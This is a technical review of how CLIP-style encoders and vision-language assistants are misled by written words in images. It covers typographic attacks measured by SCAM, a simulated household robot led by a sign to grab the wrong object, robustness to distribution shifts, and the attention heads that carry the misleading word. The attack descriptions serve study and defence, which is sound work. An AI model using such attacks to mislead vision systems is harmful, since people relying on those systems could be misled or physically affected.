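A model that scores below 50% chooses the written word more often than the object. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the encoder in many later systems, chose the word for about 60% of the handwritten notes and 73% of the printed ones.

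The average drop understates the effect on fully trained models. The 99 models include about a dozen that learned from relatively few image-caption pairs, and the notes hardly affected these. Without those models, the average drop from handwriting would be about 30 points.

According to the study, printed words are a good substitute for handwriting in tests. They are a good guide to which pictures will mislead a model. Models with over 90% accuracy on the covered notes made errors on an average of 359 handwritten notes, and 341 of these also caused errors in print. But another 154 notes caused errors only in print, so tests with printed words overstate how often handwriting misleads these models. This fits CLIP's general weakness in reading handwriting.

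The test also makes errors more likely than they would be in many applications, because the word on the note is always one of just two choices. In a real application, the list of classes may not include that word.

### Training data, patch size and the size of the writing

Encoders of the same design can differ greatly in vulnerability depending on their training data. *SCAM* compares several ViT-B/16 models trained on selections from CommonPool, a public collection of web pictures and their texts. Each model trained on about a billion examples and recognised at least 97% of the objects when the words were covered.

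| How the training pairs were selected | Accuracy with handwritten words |
|---|---:|
| Text overlaps with ImageNet class names | 91.8 |
| Picture resembles ImageNet pictures | 91.0 |
| Basic rules | 90.1 |
| No selection | 88.7 |
| LAION's rules | 79.2 |
| High similarity according to OpenAI's CLIP | 71.2 |

Selecting pairs with CLIP lowered the score by 17.5 points compared with no selection. The larger ViT-L/14 models dropped by about as much, from 74.7% without selection to 57.6% with the CLIP filter. We would expect this if parrot captions, which a CLIP filter favours, make models more vulnerable. The researchers suggest that the filter passes the weakness on to the next model. However, they did not count the parrot captions in each selection, and LAION's rules, which also use a CLIP score, made no difference to the larger model.

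More training can also make a model more vulnerable to written words. ViT-B/32 models trained on 128 million examples were right about 90% of the time with or without a readable word. One trained on 13 billion examples recognised 98.9% of the objects when the words were covered, but only 79.3% when the handwriting was visible. Evidently, the models with less training had learned to tell most objects apart but had not become susceptible to handwriting.

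Patch size probably matters because an encoder needs fine detail to read. Among models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32, with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, scored 74.7%, and ViT-B/16 scored 69.2%. Three of the four models with 14-pixel patches scored between 62 and 63%. The fourth, the largest of the group, scored 70.9%, so patch size is not the only factor. Across all 99 models, *SCAM* found no clear relation between parameter count and the drop in accuracy.

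Larger notes caused more errors, presumably because their words are easier to read. But raising the resolution of the whole picture does not always increase errors. The error rate of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 40.1% to 33.9% when the input size rose from 224 to 336 pixels, whereas that of SigLIP's ViT-B/16 rose from 81.4% to 85.7% between 224 and 512 pixels.

Models that read better don't always confuse words with objects more often. OpenCLIP's embeddings of single printed words were closer to the typed words than those of OpenAI's CLIP in Lin and colleagues' test, but the models trained on LAION-2B were less affected by misleading notes.

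SigLIP models were among the most resistant, but it's unclear how much of this comes from their loss function. When trained on the same data, SigLIP models averaged 75.8% and CLIP models 69.0%, though there were only two of each type. A multilingual SigLIP model scored 89.7%, compared with 81.0% for the ordinary version with the same input size. *SCAM* used only English notes, so the multilingual model may have done better because it had been trained less on linking English words to pictures.

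### Assistants that receive the patches

Assistants such as GPT-4o combine an image encoder with a language model, so people can ask them questions about a picture. *SCAM* gave eleven assistants the same photographs and asked whether each photograph showed the object or the thing named on the note.

| Assistant | Word covered | Handwritten word |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5 | 58.4 |
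| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

These assistants date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe the newest ones. The figures differ widely among assistants that recognise nearly every object when the word is covered.

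LLaVA is the most informative case because every version tested uses the same image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel pictures. That encoder correctly identified only 33.9% of the photographs with handwriting when used alone for zero-shot classification, while the largest LLaVA correctly identified 84.9%. The encoder must therefore preserve information about the object that zero-shot classification doesn't use.

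An assistant such as LLaVA can use this information because it receives a separate vector for each patch of the picture, 576 of them for a 336-pixel picture with 14-pixel patches. Zero-shot CLIP reduces the whole picture to one vector, in which the apple and the note are already mixed. In LLaVA, a small trained network converts the patch vectors to the format of the language model's word vectors, and the language model processes them together with the typed question. The vectors for patches on the apple can still contain mostly information about the fruit, while those for patches on the note contain the word. If the user asks what the object is, the language model's attention heads can draw more on the apple's patches.

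The language model can also inherit the error, because patches exchange information inside the image encoder and a patch on the apple may already contain part of the word's meaning. The language model also has to learn which patches matter for each question, and common training questions about signs and documents reward it for relying on the writing. The two choices in the question also repeat the word on the note, which may make that word more prominent.

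*SCAM* found that a more resistant encoder did not make LLaVA more accurate on the handwritten notes. The researchers trained a version of LLaVA with CLIPA, a CLIP-type encoder that scored 74.8% on the notes in zero-shot classification. This version scored 45.5%, compared with 54.7% for LLaVA with OpenAI's encoder. One possible reason is that the zero-shot test measures the encoder's final embedding, whereas LLaVA uses the patch embeddings. But the new version was also less accurate when the words were covered (89.7% against 97.2%), and the researchers did not tune its training, so the experiment shows only that resistance does not automatically transfer from an encoder to a model that uses it.

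The researchers attribute much of the difference between assistants to the size of the language model. Within both LLaVA and Gemma, the largest version was clearly the most resistant to misleading text, but larger models did not always do better. LLaVA did not improve between 7 and 13 billion parameters, Gemma 3 got worse between 4 and 12 billion, and the 90-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the largest LLaVA. LLaVA's 34-billion-parameter version also uses a language model from another family, so its resistance may not be due to size alone. Larger LLaVA models are also better at answering questions about text in pictures, so an assistant can be misled less often without reading less well.

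### Questions about colour and number

Misleading text affects more than how models name objects. Cheng and colleagues printed wrong answers on pictures and asked LLaVA 1.5 to identify objects and colours, count things, and answer questions that require everyday knowledge.

| Question | Without the wrong answer | With the wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Objects | 97.8 | 35.6 |
| Colours | 89.5 | 59.5 |
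| Numbers | 74.4 | 40.0 |
| Everyday knowledge | 88.3 | 45.7 |

Average accuracy fell by 42.3 points. InstructBLIP, another assistant of that period, lost 27.1 points on the same pictures.

The size of the loss varied with the wording of the question. It was 31.6 points when Cheng and colleagues told LLaVA to focus on the visual content and answer directly, 24.1 when they asked it to describe the picture before answering, and 18.2 when they asked for a detailed description and then for further details.

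A description probably helps because the model puts what is visible into words before it chooses an answer. Once LLaVA has written that the picture shows a cat, its answer can draw on that sentence as well as on the image patches. Warning the model seems to help less. When *SCAM* added the instruction "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to its question, the assistants remained about as vulnerable as before.

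### A robot that picks up the wrong object

A wrong label can have physical consequences when a robot acts on it. Iranmanesh and Liu studied this with HomeRobot, a simulated household robot that finds an object, picks it up and takes it to another place. They say written words do not mislead DETIC, the detector the original robot uses to recognise objects. They added CLIP to make the robot resemble other systems that use CLIP to find objects by name.

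In the modified robot, DETIC still locates each object, and CLIP compares the part of the picture showing that object with the name of the robot's target. If the similarity exceeds 0.28, the robot records the object as the target. Iranmanesh and Liu chose this threshold to separate the right objects from the others.

They then put a sign with the target's name in the simulated home. The sign could score as high as the real object, since CLIP compares both with the same name. Raising the threshold would not help, because it would also exclude real objects.

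Without a sign, the robot completed only 10 of the 1,199 tasks in the original validation set. In another 49, it failed only at the last step, putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu used these 59 tasks so that they would not count the robot's ordinary failures as effects of the sign. With the sign present, the robot picked up something other than the target in 40 of the 59 tasks (68%). It took the sign itself in 37 of those 40, and in seven of the 40 it also completed the delivery.

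The errors lasted because the robot stores each object's label in a three-dimensional map and does not check it again before picking the object up. In several cases, it saw the sign, explored other parts of the home and then returned to the recorded position. A later, correct view of the real object could not correct the first mistake.

In the remaining 19 tasks, the sign had no visible effect. Iranmanesh and Liu attribute this to viewing angle and to objects that blocked the view.

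The result shows that a recognition error can lead a robot to take the wrong action, but 68% is not an estimate for household robots in general, because Iranmanesh and Liu placed the sign where the robot would encounter it before the real object, and their simulation simplifies physical grasping. They also do not report a comparison with an unrelated word on the sign, which would show how often any new object in the robot's path distracts it.

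Their review of earlier work also cites CHAI, a study in which signs misled ground vehicles controlled by vision-language models in more than 87% of real-world trials. The CHAI researchers had optimised both the wording and the appearance of the signs, so the two rates are not comparable.

### Ordinary signs and packaging

A word can mislead a model without anyone intending it to. A crate marked "bananas" may contain onions, and a café may be called "The Library". Goh and colleagues' contribution notes mention that Chelsea Voss found "in-the-wild" attacks on the zero-shot classifier, but do not describe them. The name on the "EMILY" bag, which distracted CLIP in Lin and colleagues' test, is a mild case of the same problem.

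In three of the 40 cases in the robot study's deliberate test, the robot made an accidental error by picking up a knife that was in front of the sign. The part of the picture that DETIC had marked as the knife also showed the sign in the background, and CLIP gave the whole area a high similarity to the target's name. A shop sign behind a person or a poster behind a chair could have the same effect.

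Most writing on packaging matches the contents. The word "soup" on a can of soup moves the image's embedding toward the correct label and can help a model when the can is hard to see. Reading may therefore raise a model's average accuracy on ordinary photographs, even if it causes errors on the few pictures where word and object disagree.

How often reading causes errors in ordinary use depends on how many pictures contain a readable word that supports a wrong answer, and on how often such a word changes the model's choice. For example, if 1% of a shop's product photographs contained such a word and it misled the model in 40% of them, reading would cause errors in 0.4% of all the photographs. In the tests by Goh, Wang and their colleagues and in *SCAM*, the researchers added a misleading word to every picture, so the results show how often such a word changes the model's choice but not how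 common such words are in ordinary photographs.

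## What the same training gains in robustness

CLIP's training makes it vulnerable to misleading words in images, but also much better than ImageNet classifiers at recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as sketches and paintings. The improvement seems to come mostly from the variety of the training pictures, while the vulnerability probably comes from the captions.

### Effective robustness

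A model may recognise more sketches than another simply because it is a better classifier overall. Among networks trained on ImageNet, those with higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures usually have higher accuracy on sketches too, so a higher sketch score alone isn't evidence of greater robustness.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which compared 204 models, deals with this by fitting a curve $\beta$ to ordinary models. The curve predicts accuracy under a distribution shift from accuracy on the original test set. If model $f$ has accuracy $\text{acc}_1(f)$ on the original pictures and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ on the shifted ones, its effective robustness is

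$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

The curve is a straight line when both accuracies $a$ are written as log-odds, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. Suppose ordinary models with 70% accuracy on ImageNet recognise 20% of sketches. A new model that also has 70% accuracy on ImageNet but recognises 30% of sketches has an effective robustness of 10 points. An ordinary model that improves on both tests moves along the curve, so its effective robustness stays near zero.

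Making a model worse can also give it positive effective robustness. If half of the ordinary model's answers were replaced with random guesses, its accuracy would fall to about 35% on ImageNet and 10% on sketches. Ordinary models with 35% on ImageNet might recognise only 4% of sketches, so the damaged model would have an effective robustness of 6 points. The 2020 study therefore also measures relative robustness, the change a method makes to accuracy on the shifted pictures. A useful method should raise both, but none of the 204 models had large values of both.

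### CLIP's results in 2021

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model, a ViT-L/14 that takes 336-pixel images, with a ResNet-101 that was trained on ImageNet and had the same accuracy on it. The table gives both models' accuracy in percent.

| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2: new photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
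| ImageNet Sketch: black-and-white sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet: real objects in random poses and places | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R: paintings and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

The largest difference, on ImageNet-A, is also the least fair, because that dataset contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. A ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same design, so it was bound to do badly. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, which leaves fewer possible wrong answers and helps explain why CLIP did better there than on ImageNet. The results on sketches and ObjectNet don't have ImageNet-A's selection problem, and CLIP still leads by at least 35 points on both.

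Radford and colleagues also used two sets of video frames. The CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on all seven shifted test sets by up to 75%.

### Studying for the exam

*CLIP*, OpenAI's blog post introducing the model, compares an ImageNet classifier to a student who prepares for an exam using only past papers. Such a classifier can learn cues that work only in ImageNet's photographs. Zero-shot CLIP never trains on ImageNet's labels, so it has less opportunity to learn such cues, though it can still use misleading cues that ImageNet shares with the web.

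The linear probe that raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy to 85.4% tested this idea, because it was trained on ImageNet's own labelled pictures. Accuracy also rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet, but it fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. Radford and colleagues also found that CLIP's effective robustness shrank as they used more labelled pictures per class, and was mostly gone with the full training set.

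Fitting the probe to ImageNet preserved most of what CLIP could already do. The probe still recognised about 57% of the sketches, more than twice as many as the ResNet-101. Its effective robustness fell mainly because its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76% to 85%, which raised the accuracy the curve predicts for it.

Later work found the same pattern. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorts the pictures in each class by how strongly they show cues that often accompany the object without being part of it, then compares accuracy on the pictures with the most and the fewest such cues. Fitting a linear classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP's unchanged image encoder clearly lowered effective robustness. Because the features stayed the same, the loss must come from how the last layer weights them. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that OpenCLIP models also lose effective robustness when the whole model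 is trained further on ImageNet, but keep a significant part of it.

Avoiding ImageNet's labels is thus part of the explanation. It doesn't explain how CLIP learned to recognise sketches in the first place.

### Captions or pictures

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) lists five differences between CLIP and an ImageNet classifier that could explain CLIP's robustness: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the captions, the use of written class descriptions at test time, and the contrastive loss.

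Earlier experiments had already ruled out the number of training pictures alone as the cause of the robustness gain. Removing a random part of a training set lowers accuracy on both the original and the shifted pictures, so the model moves down the curve relating the two accuracies but stays the same distance from it.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training pictures and called the collection ImageNet-Captions. This text contains the name of the picture's class in 94% of cases. The researchers then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder on the pictures and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same encoder on the pictures and labels.

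The two kinds of model followed roughly the same curve, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The best caption-trained model reached 31.5% on ImageNet, 10.9% on renditions and 2.7% on sketches. When Fang and colleagues started with OpenAI's text encoder, which had already been trained on 400 million captions, accuracy rose but effective robustness did not.

These accuracies are so low that a modest benefit from captions would be hard to detect, especially on sketches. Captions may also help only when the pictures are varied enough. A second experiment is more informative on both points because it uses YFCC-15M, a larger and more varied collection of 14.8 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions.

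Fang and colleagues trained a standard CLIP model on all the pictures and captions in this collection. They first trained a second model on the pictures alone with SimCLR, which, like DINOv2, matches altered views of a picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one class, and trained the second model further on these as an ordinary classifier. Both models used a ViT-B/16 encoder.

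| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted pictures |
|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Pictures alone, then class labels | 35.7 | 18.8 |

Each model keeps about 53% of its ImageNet accuracy on the shifted pictures, and their effective robustness is similar. The second model still relies partly on language, because its labels come from captions, but it has no text encoder and learns only which class each caption names.

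Fang and colleagues found little support for the two remaining causes. Contrastive methods that learned only from ImageNet pictures gave little or no effective robustness. The researchers also ran more than a hundred tests with different class descriptions, some with random words added. Some wordings raised CLIP's effective robustness, but only by lowering its accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would.

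The remaining explanation for the robustness is the kind of pictures used in training. Captions matter indirectly, because they let researchers train on hundreds of millions of varied pictures without paying anyone to label them. But a network trained on varied pictures with class labels can gain similar robustness without learning to represent a written word and the object it names similarly. Robustness and the confusion of words with objects therefore seem to have largely separate causes, even though CLIP acquires both in the same training run.

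### Pictures that resemble the test

This may not be robustness at all, because the web contains many sketches and a sketch may be nothing new to CLIP. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined this possibility in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-2B.

LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch test pictures, compared with only 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised 69% of the sketches that had a near-duplicate in the training data, but 35% of those whose closest training picture was quite different. This does not by itself prove that the similar pictures caused the success, since a sketch in a common style may also be easier to recognise.

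Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again. Let $s(t,x)$ be the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of a test picture $t$ and a training picture $x$. For each test picture $t_i$, they first found its closest match in ImageNet's training set,

$$s_i = \max_{x \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t_i, x)$$

and then deleted every LAION picture with $s(t_i,x) > s_i$. After this, no remaining LAION picture was closer to a test picture than the closest ImageNet picture was. They began with 200 million LAION pictures, from which they had already removed duplicates, and added ImageNet's training pictures with captions of the form "a photo of a …". The table shows the accuracy of ViT-B/32 models trained from scratch.

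| Pictures removed before training | ImageNet | Sketches | Renditions | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 44.0 |
| 8.3 million, close to the sketches | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 | 44.1 |
| 12.4 million, close to any of six test sets | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 44.4 |

Removing the sketches' closest matches from the training data lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. An ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would recognise only about 14% of the sketches, so the model's effective robustness, its lead over such a classifier, was still about 31 points, compared with 36 before. Close matches explain about a seventh of the original lead. Removing similar pictures made almost no difference on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, for which LAION had few unusually close matches anyway.

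Exact copies matter even less. Radford and colleagues searched OpenAI's training data for duplicates of pictures from 35 test sets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the duplicates rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

But the experiment does not show that CLIP can recognise objects in a style it has never seen. The researchers removed sketches that were very close to a test picture and left many others. If the test picture is a sketch of a dog, CLIP may still recognise it by combining what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave this possibility open. They did not try to remove all sketches because it is hard to say what counts as one. Tattoos and small drawings on objects in photographs are doubtful cases.

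They also ran the opposite experiment, discarding the training pictures least like the test sets. A model trained on the 100 million most similar pictures roughly matched one trained on 200 million. So the pictures' similarity to the test sets matters as well as their number, even though the closest matches are not essential.

Both studies trace robustness to the collection of training pictures. Fang and colleagues found that changing what accompanied the pictures had little effect on robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the most obvious kind of helpful picture, which had a limited effect. The most likely remaining cause is variety, such as having seen many kinds of objects in many styles, but neither study directly changed how varied the pictures were.

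### Unusual backgrounds

A model that recognises sketches may still rely on backgrounds in photographs, because the contrastive loss rewards this. If most pictures captioned "polar bear" show snow, then snow helps the model pick the right caption out of 32,768, and nothing in the loss requires it to distinguish the snow from the bear.

Wang, Lin and Chen (2024) tested this in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* with CounterAnimal, a set of photographs that show animals against either common backgrounds or plausible but unusual ones. CLIP models with different encoders and training data were notably less accurate on the unusual backgrounds. These backgrounds had only a limited effect on ImageNet classifiers, some of which were more robust than CLIP. Wang, Lin and Chen also argue on theoretical grounds that CLIP's objective offers no extra protection against spurious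 cues, which agrees with Fang and colleagues' experiments. Larger models and better training data reduced the problem.

How the photographs were chosen affects this comparison. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes CounterAnimal as designed specifically to challenge CLIP models. ImageNet-A, similarly, consists of photographs that a ResNet misclassified. Each set is likely to exaggerate the weakness of the kind of model it targets.

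The drop may also have causes other than the background. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, every CLIP model was at least 5 points less accurate on the unusual group. For two of the larger models, the gaps stayed at about 10 and 6 points even with a method that separates the animal from its surroundings. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) covered different regions of the photographs and measured how CLIP's predictions changed. It attributes the errors mainly to unusual viewpoints, differences in the animal's size, and confusion between similar animals.

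A better test places the same objects on different backgrounds. The Waterbirds pictures do this with birds on land and on water, and the model only has to decide whether each is a waterbird or a landbird. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives these accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP:

| Bird | On water | On land |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbird | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Landbird | 90.5 | 99.1 |

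The wrong background lowers CLIP's accuracy by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds. Viewpoint and species can't explain these drops, so CLIP does use the background as evidence, whatever causes its errors on CounterAnimal. The figures don't show whether an ImageNet classifier would do better.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) provides a few direct comparisons. In one, the researchers added random noise only to the background of photographs of loggerhead turtles. CLIP's ViT-B/32 was more robust than one standard classifier and less robust than two others. Its accuracy fell by 53.8 points, compared with 73.8 for ResNet-50, 35.4 for EfficientNet-B7, and 30.8 for a ViT-B/32 without CLIP's training. This test covers a single class, chosen as an example, and the percentages are consistent with a set of only 65 pictures.

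*From What to How* (2025) covers more cases. The study searched for internal components of CLIP that contribute unexpectedly strongly to confident predictions, and found more than 220 cases in which they lead to errors. Some involve misleading visual cues such as backgrounds, and others involve ambiguous class names or written words. The researchers added 50 misleading cues already known from ImageNet and measured how reliably CLIP and linear classifiers rank real pictures of a class above misleading ones. CLIP did better with visual cues but significantly worse with ambiguous names and written words.

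CLIP still uses backgrounds as evidence, and whether it does so more or less than a single-task classifier depends on the test and the models compared.

### Computed perturbations

Sketches, new poses and unusual backgrounds are called natural shifts because people drew or photographed the test pictures instead of altering existing ones by computer. Wang and colleagues, who printed wrong class names on ImageNet pictures, also tested other kinds of change and found that, outside natural shifts, CLIP was generally no more robust than the corresponding ImageNet classifiers.

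It is easy to see why varied pictures would not protect a model against perturbations that an attacker computes for it. Suppose the attacker wants CLIP to choose class $c$ instead of the correct class $y$. Let $g$ be the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the difference between the two similarities, $u \cdot (t_c - t_y)$. A small change $\delta$ to the picture changes this difference by about $g \cdot \delta$. If no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to move each one by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient, which changes the difference by about

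$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect on a model's output. This applies both to caption-trained models, which compare pictures with text embeddings, and to ImageNet classifiers, which use class weights instead. Web pictures vary in style, lighting and subject, but hardly any have thousands of pixels changed together in the direction that most increases a particular network's error.

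Training a model to resist computed perturbations does not make it robust in general. Of the 89 models in *Spuriosity Rankings*, ResNets trained this way had the lowest effective robustness to missing cues such as backgrounds.

### Newer encoders

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compares OpenAI's CLIP with SigLIP 2 and with "robust CLIP", a version designed to be more robust. The tests include ImageNet-A; RTA-100, a set of photographs with misleading written words; and LangAdv, a set of difficult pictures made with the help of language. CLIP scored only 38.25% on LangAdv. Robust CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, both lower than CLIP's scores, so its design seems to have helped against some changes at the expense of others.

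SigLIP 2 was more robust than both in nearly all the tests. The study suggests that the reason may be more varied or better targeted training data. That would agree with Fang and colleagues, but the comparison can't establish this, because SigLIP 2's training also differs from CLIP's in many other ways. Larger size probably helps too. In *From What to How*, larger CLIP models did consistently better than smaller ones, both with misleading pictures and at telling a class from unrelated classes.

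### Old and new failures

The evidence on texture is the least complete. CLIP's results on sketches show that it can recognise many objects without their usual colours and surfaces. They do not show which cue it relies on when shape and texture conflict, as in the picture of a cat with elephant skin that ResNet-50 misclassified. A model could use shape when that is the only cue and still rely more on texture when both are available.

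| Change to the picture | Single-task classifiers | Contrastive models | The failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, such as sketches and paintings | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy falls much less, mainly thanks to varied training pictures | Shrinks |
| Unusual background | Often lowers accuracy | Also lowers accuracy, by more or less depending on the test | Remains |
| Texture that conflicts with shape | Texture often decides the answer | Open; success on sketches does not settle it | Open |
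| Computed perturbation | Can force a wrong answer | Generally no more robust | Remains |
| Misleading written word | Acts as a visual pattern; the model chooses the named class no more often than by accident | The meaning of the word can decide the answer | New |

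## Where in the network reading happens

Zero-shot CLIP takes the image embedding from the class token alone, so a written word can change the answer only if attention heads carry information about the word from the patches that show the letters to that token.

### When the word reaches the class token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to find the layers where reading happens. They printed the name of a wrong class at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, so that every picture had one label for its object and another for its word. At each layer of five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG, they trained two probes on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the word.

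The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the early layers, improved abruptly in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model. The final class token therefore almost always encodes the printed word. In zero-shot classification, the same models named the right object on only 47 to 62% of such pictures.

Hufe and colleagues also compared the class token before and after each part of a layer. The attention heads made both probes more accurate, while the MLPs tended to make them less accurate. The MLPs may discard information, or they may only make it harder for a linear formula to use.

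These probes show when the word is in the class token, but the patches may contain it much earlier. The word probe also has to distinguish only 100 printed names, which a network could do from their shapes without representing their meanings.

### Heads that attend to writing

To find the heads that carry the word, Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs with little or no writing and added text at the bottom centre, within the two lowest rows of patches. Let $A_t(x)$ be a head's attention weight from the class token to patch $t$ in picture $x$, and let $M$ be the set of patches with text. The head's Typographic Attention Score is

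$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in M} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

Each term is the share of the head's attention to patches that falls on the text, excluding the class token's attention to itself. In a picture with 14 rows of patches, the bottom two rows contain a seventh of the patches, so a head that attends to all patches equally would have a share of at most 0.14.

Most attention heads in ViT-B showed no preference for the text. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The word probe's accuracy began to rise quickly only after the layers with these heads.

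The highest-scoring head in ViT-B also gave more attention to the patches when an ImageNet-100 picture had a printed name on it, and otherwise put more weight on the class token. Its total attention to patches was higher for a picture with a printed name than for an original picture in 88.7% of random pairs. Some original pictures also had high values, and Hufe and colleagues found watermarks and copyright tags in these.

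The added text is always at the bottom, so a head that attends to the lower edge of every picture would also score high, even if it doesn't respond to text.

### Choosing the heads to switch off

Hufe and colleagues therefore used the score only to decide which heads to test first. They switched a head off by setting its contribution to the class token to zero, leaving its effect on the patch vectors unchanged. The procedure uses labelled ImageNet-100 training pictures, with and without printed names:

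1. Rank all heads by their Typographic Attention Score.
2. Take the next head and switch it off together with the heads already selected.
3. If this does not raise accuracy on the pictures with printed names, skip the head. Stop after ten skips in a row.
4. If it does raise accuracy, but accuracy on the ordinary pictures is now at least 1 percentage point below that of the original model, stop.
5. Otherwise, add the head to the selection and return to step 2.

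A head that attends to the lower edge for some unrelated reason will usually fail at step 3.

The procedure selected 8 heads in ViT-B and between 24 and 29 in the larger models. The largest reported share is 10.1% of a model's heads (29 of 288, in ViT-L). The total of 288 seems to assume 12 heads per layer, but ViT-L/14 has 16 per layer, or 384 in all, which would make the share 7.6%.

### Shifting attention from the patches to the class token

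Another test left the selected heads on and changed only where they draw information from. Hufe and colleagues set the class token's attention to itself to a value $\alpha$ and rescaled the attention to the patches so that all weights still add up to 1:

$$A'_{\text{class}} = \alpha, \qquad A'_t = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_t}{\sum_m A_m}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the class token, 0.5 to patches with text and 0.3 to other patches. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.6 halves the attention to the patches, leaving 0.25 for those with text and 0.15 for the others. At $\alpha = 1$, the head copies nothing from any patch.

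Raising $\alpha$ made the printed word less likely to determine the answer, and lowering it made the word more likely to. (One figure caption in the study states the reverse, contradicting the equation and the reported results.) This result is stronger evidence than the probes or the attention score because it shows that what these heads copy from the patches affects the classification.

### How much switching off the heads helps

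The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the five models gained on pictures with misleading words. The first three sets are mostly or entirely pictures with handwritten notes, and the others have printed names.

| Test pictures | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| RTA-100 (1,000 pictures) | 11.9 | 16.6 |
| Disentangling (180 pictures) | 9.4 | 31.1 |
| PAINT (110 pictures) | 14.6 | 21.8 |
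| ImageNet-100 with wrong names | 16.7 | 22.1 |
| Food-101 with wrong names | 20.2 | 28.7 |
| Aircraft with wrong names | 3.5 | 16.3 |

The heads were selected using only ImageNet pictures with names printed on them, but they were useful targets well beyond that data. On ordinary pictures of ImageNet objects, food and aircraft, accuracy usually changed by less than 1 point. The exception was ViT-L, which lost 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food.

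Some of the word's influence remains. Hufe and colleagues also tried a program that finds and blurs text in a picture before CLIP processes it. The table compares the two methods' accuracy, in percent, on ImageNet-100 pictures with wrong names written on them.

| Model | Original | Heads switched off | Text blurred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
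| ViT-H | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-g | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

Blurring the word worked better than switching off the heads for every model. If the gain from blurring roughly measures the word's total effect, switching off the heads removes between 67% (ViT-g) and 92% (ViT-B) of that effect. The rest probably reaches the class token through other heads.

A reading test supports this. CLIP had to pick the word in a photograph from a list of candidates. Switching off the heads lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% for ViT-B and from 63.5% to 51.3% for ViT-H, so the models read much less accurately but could still read many of the words.

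### Skin lesions

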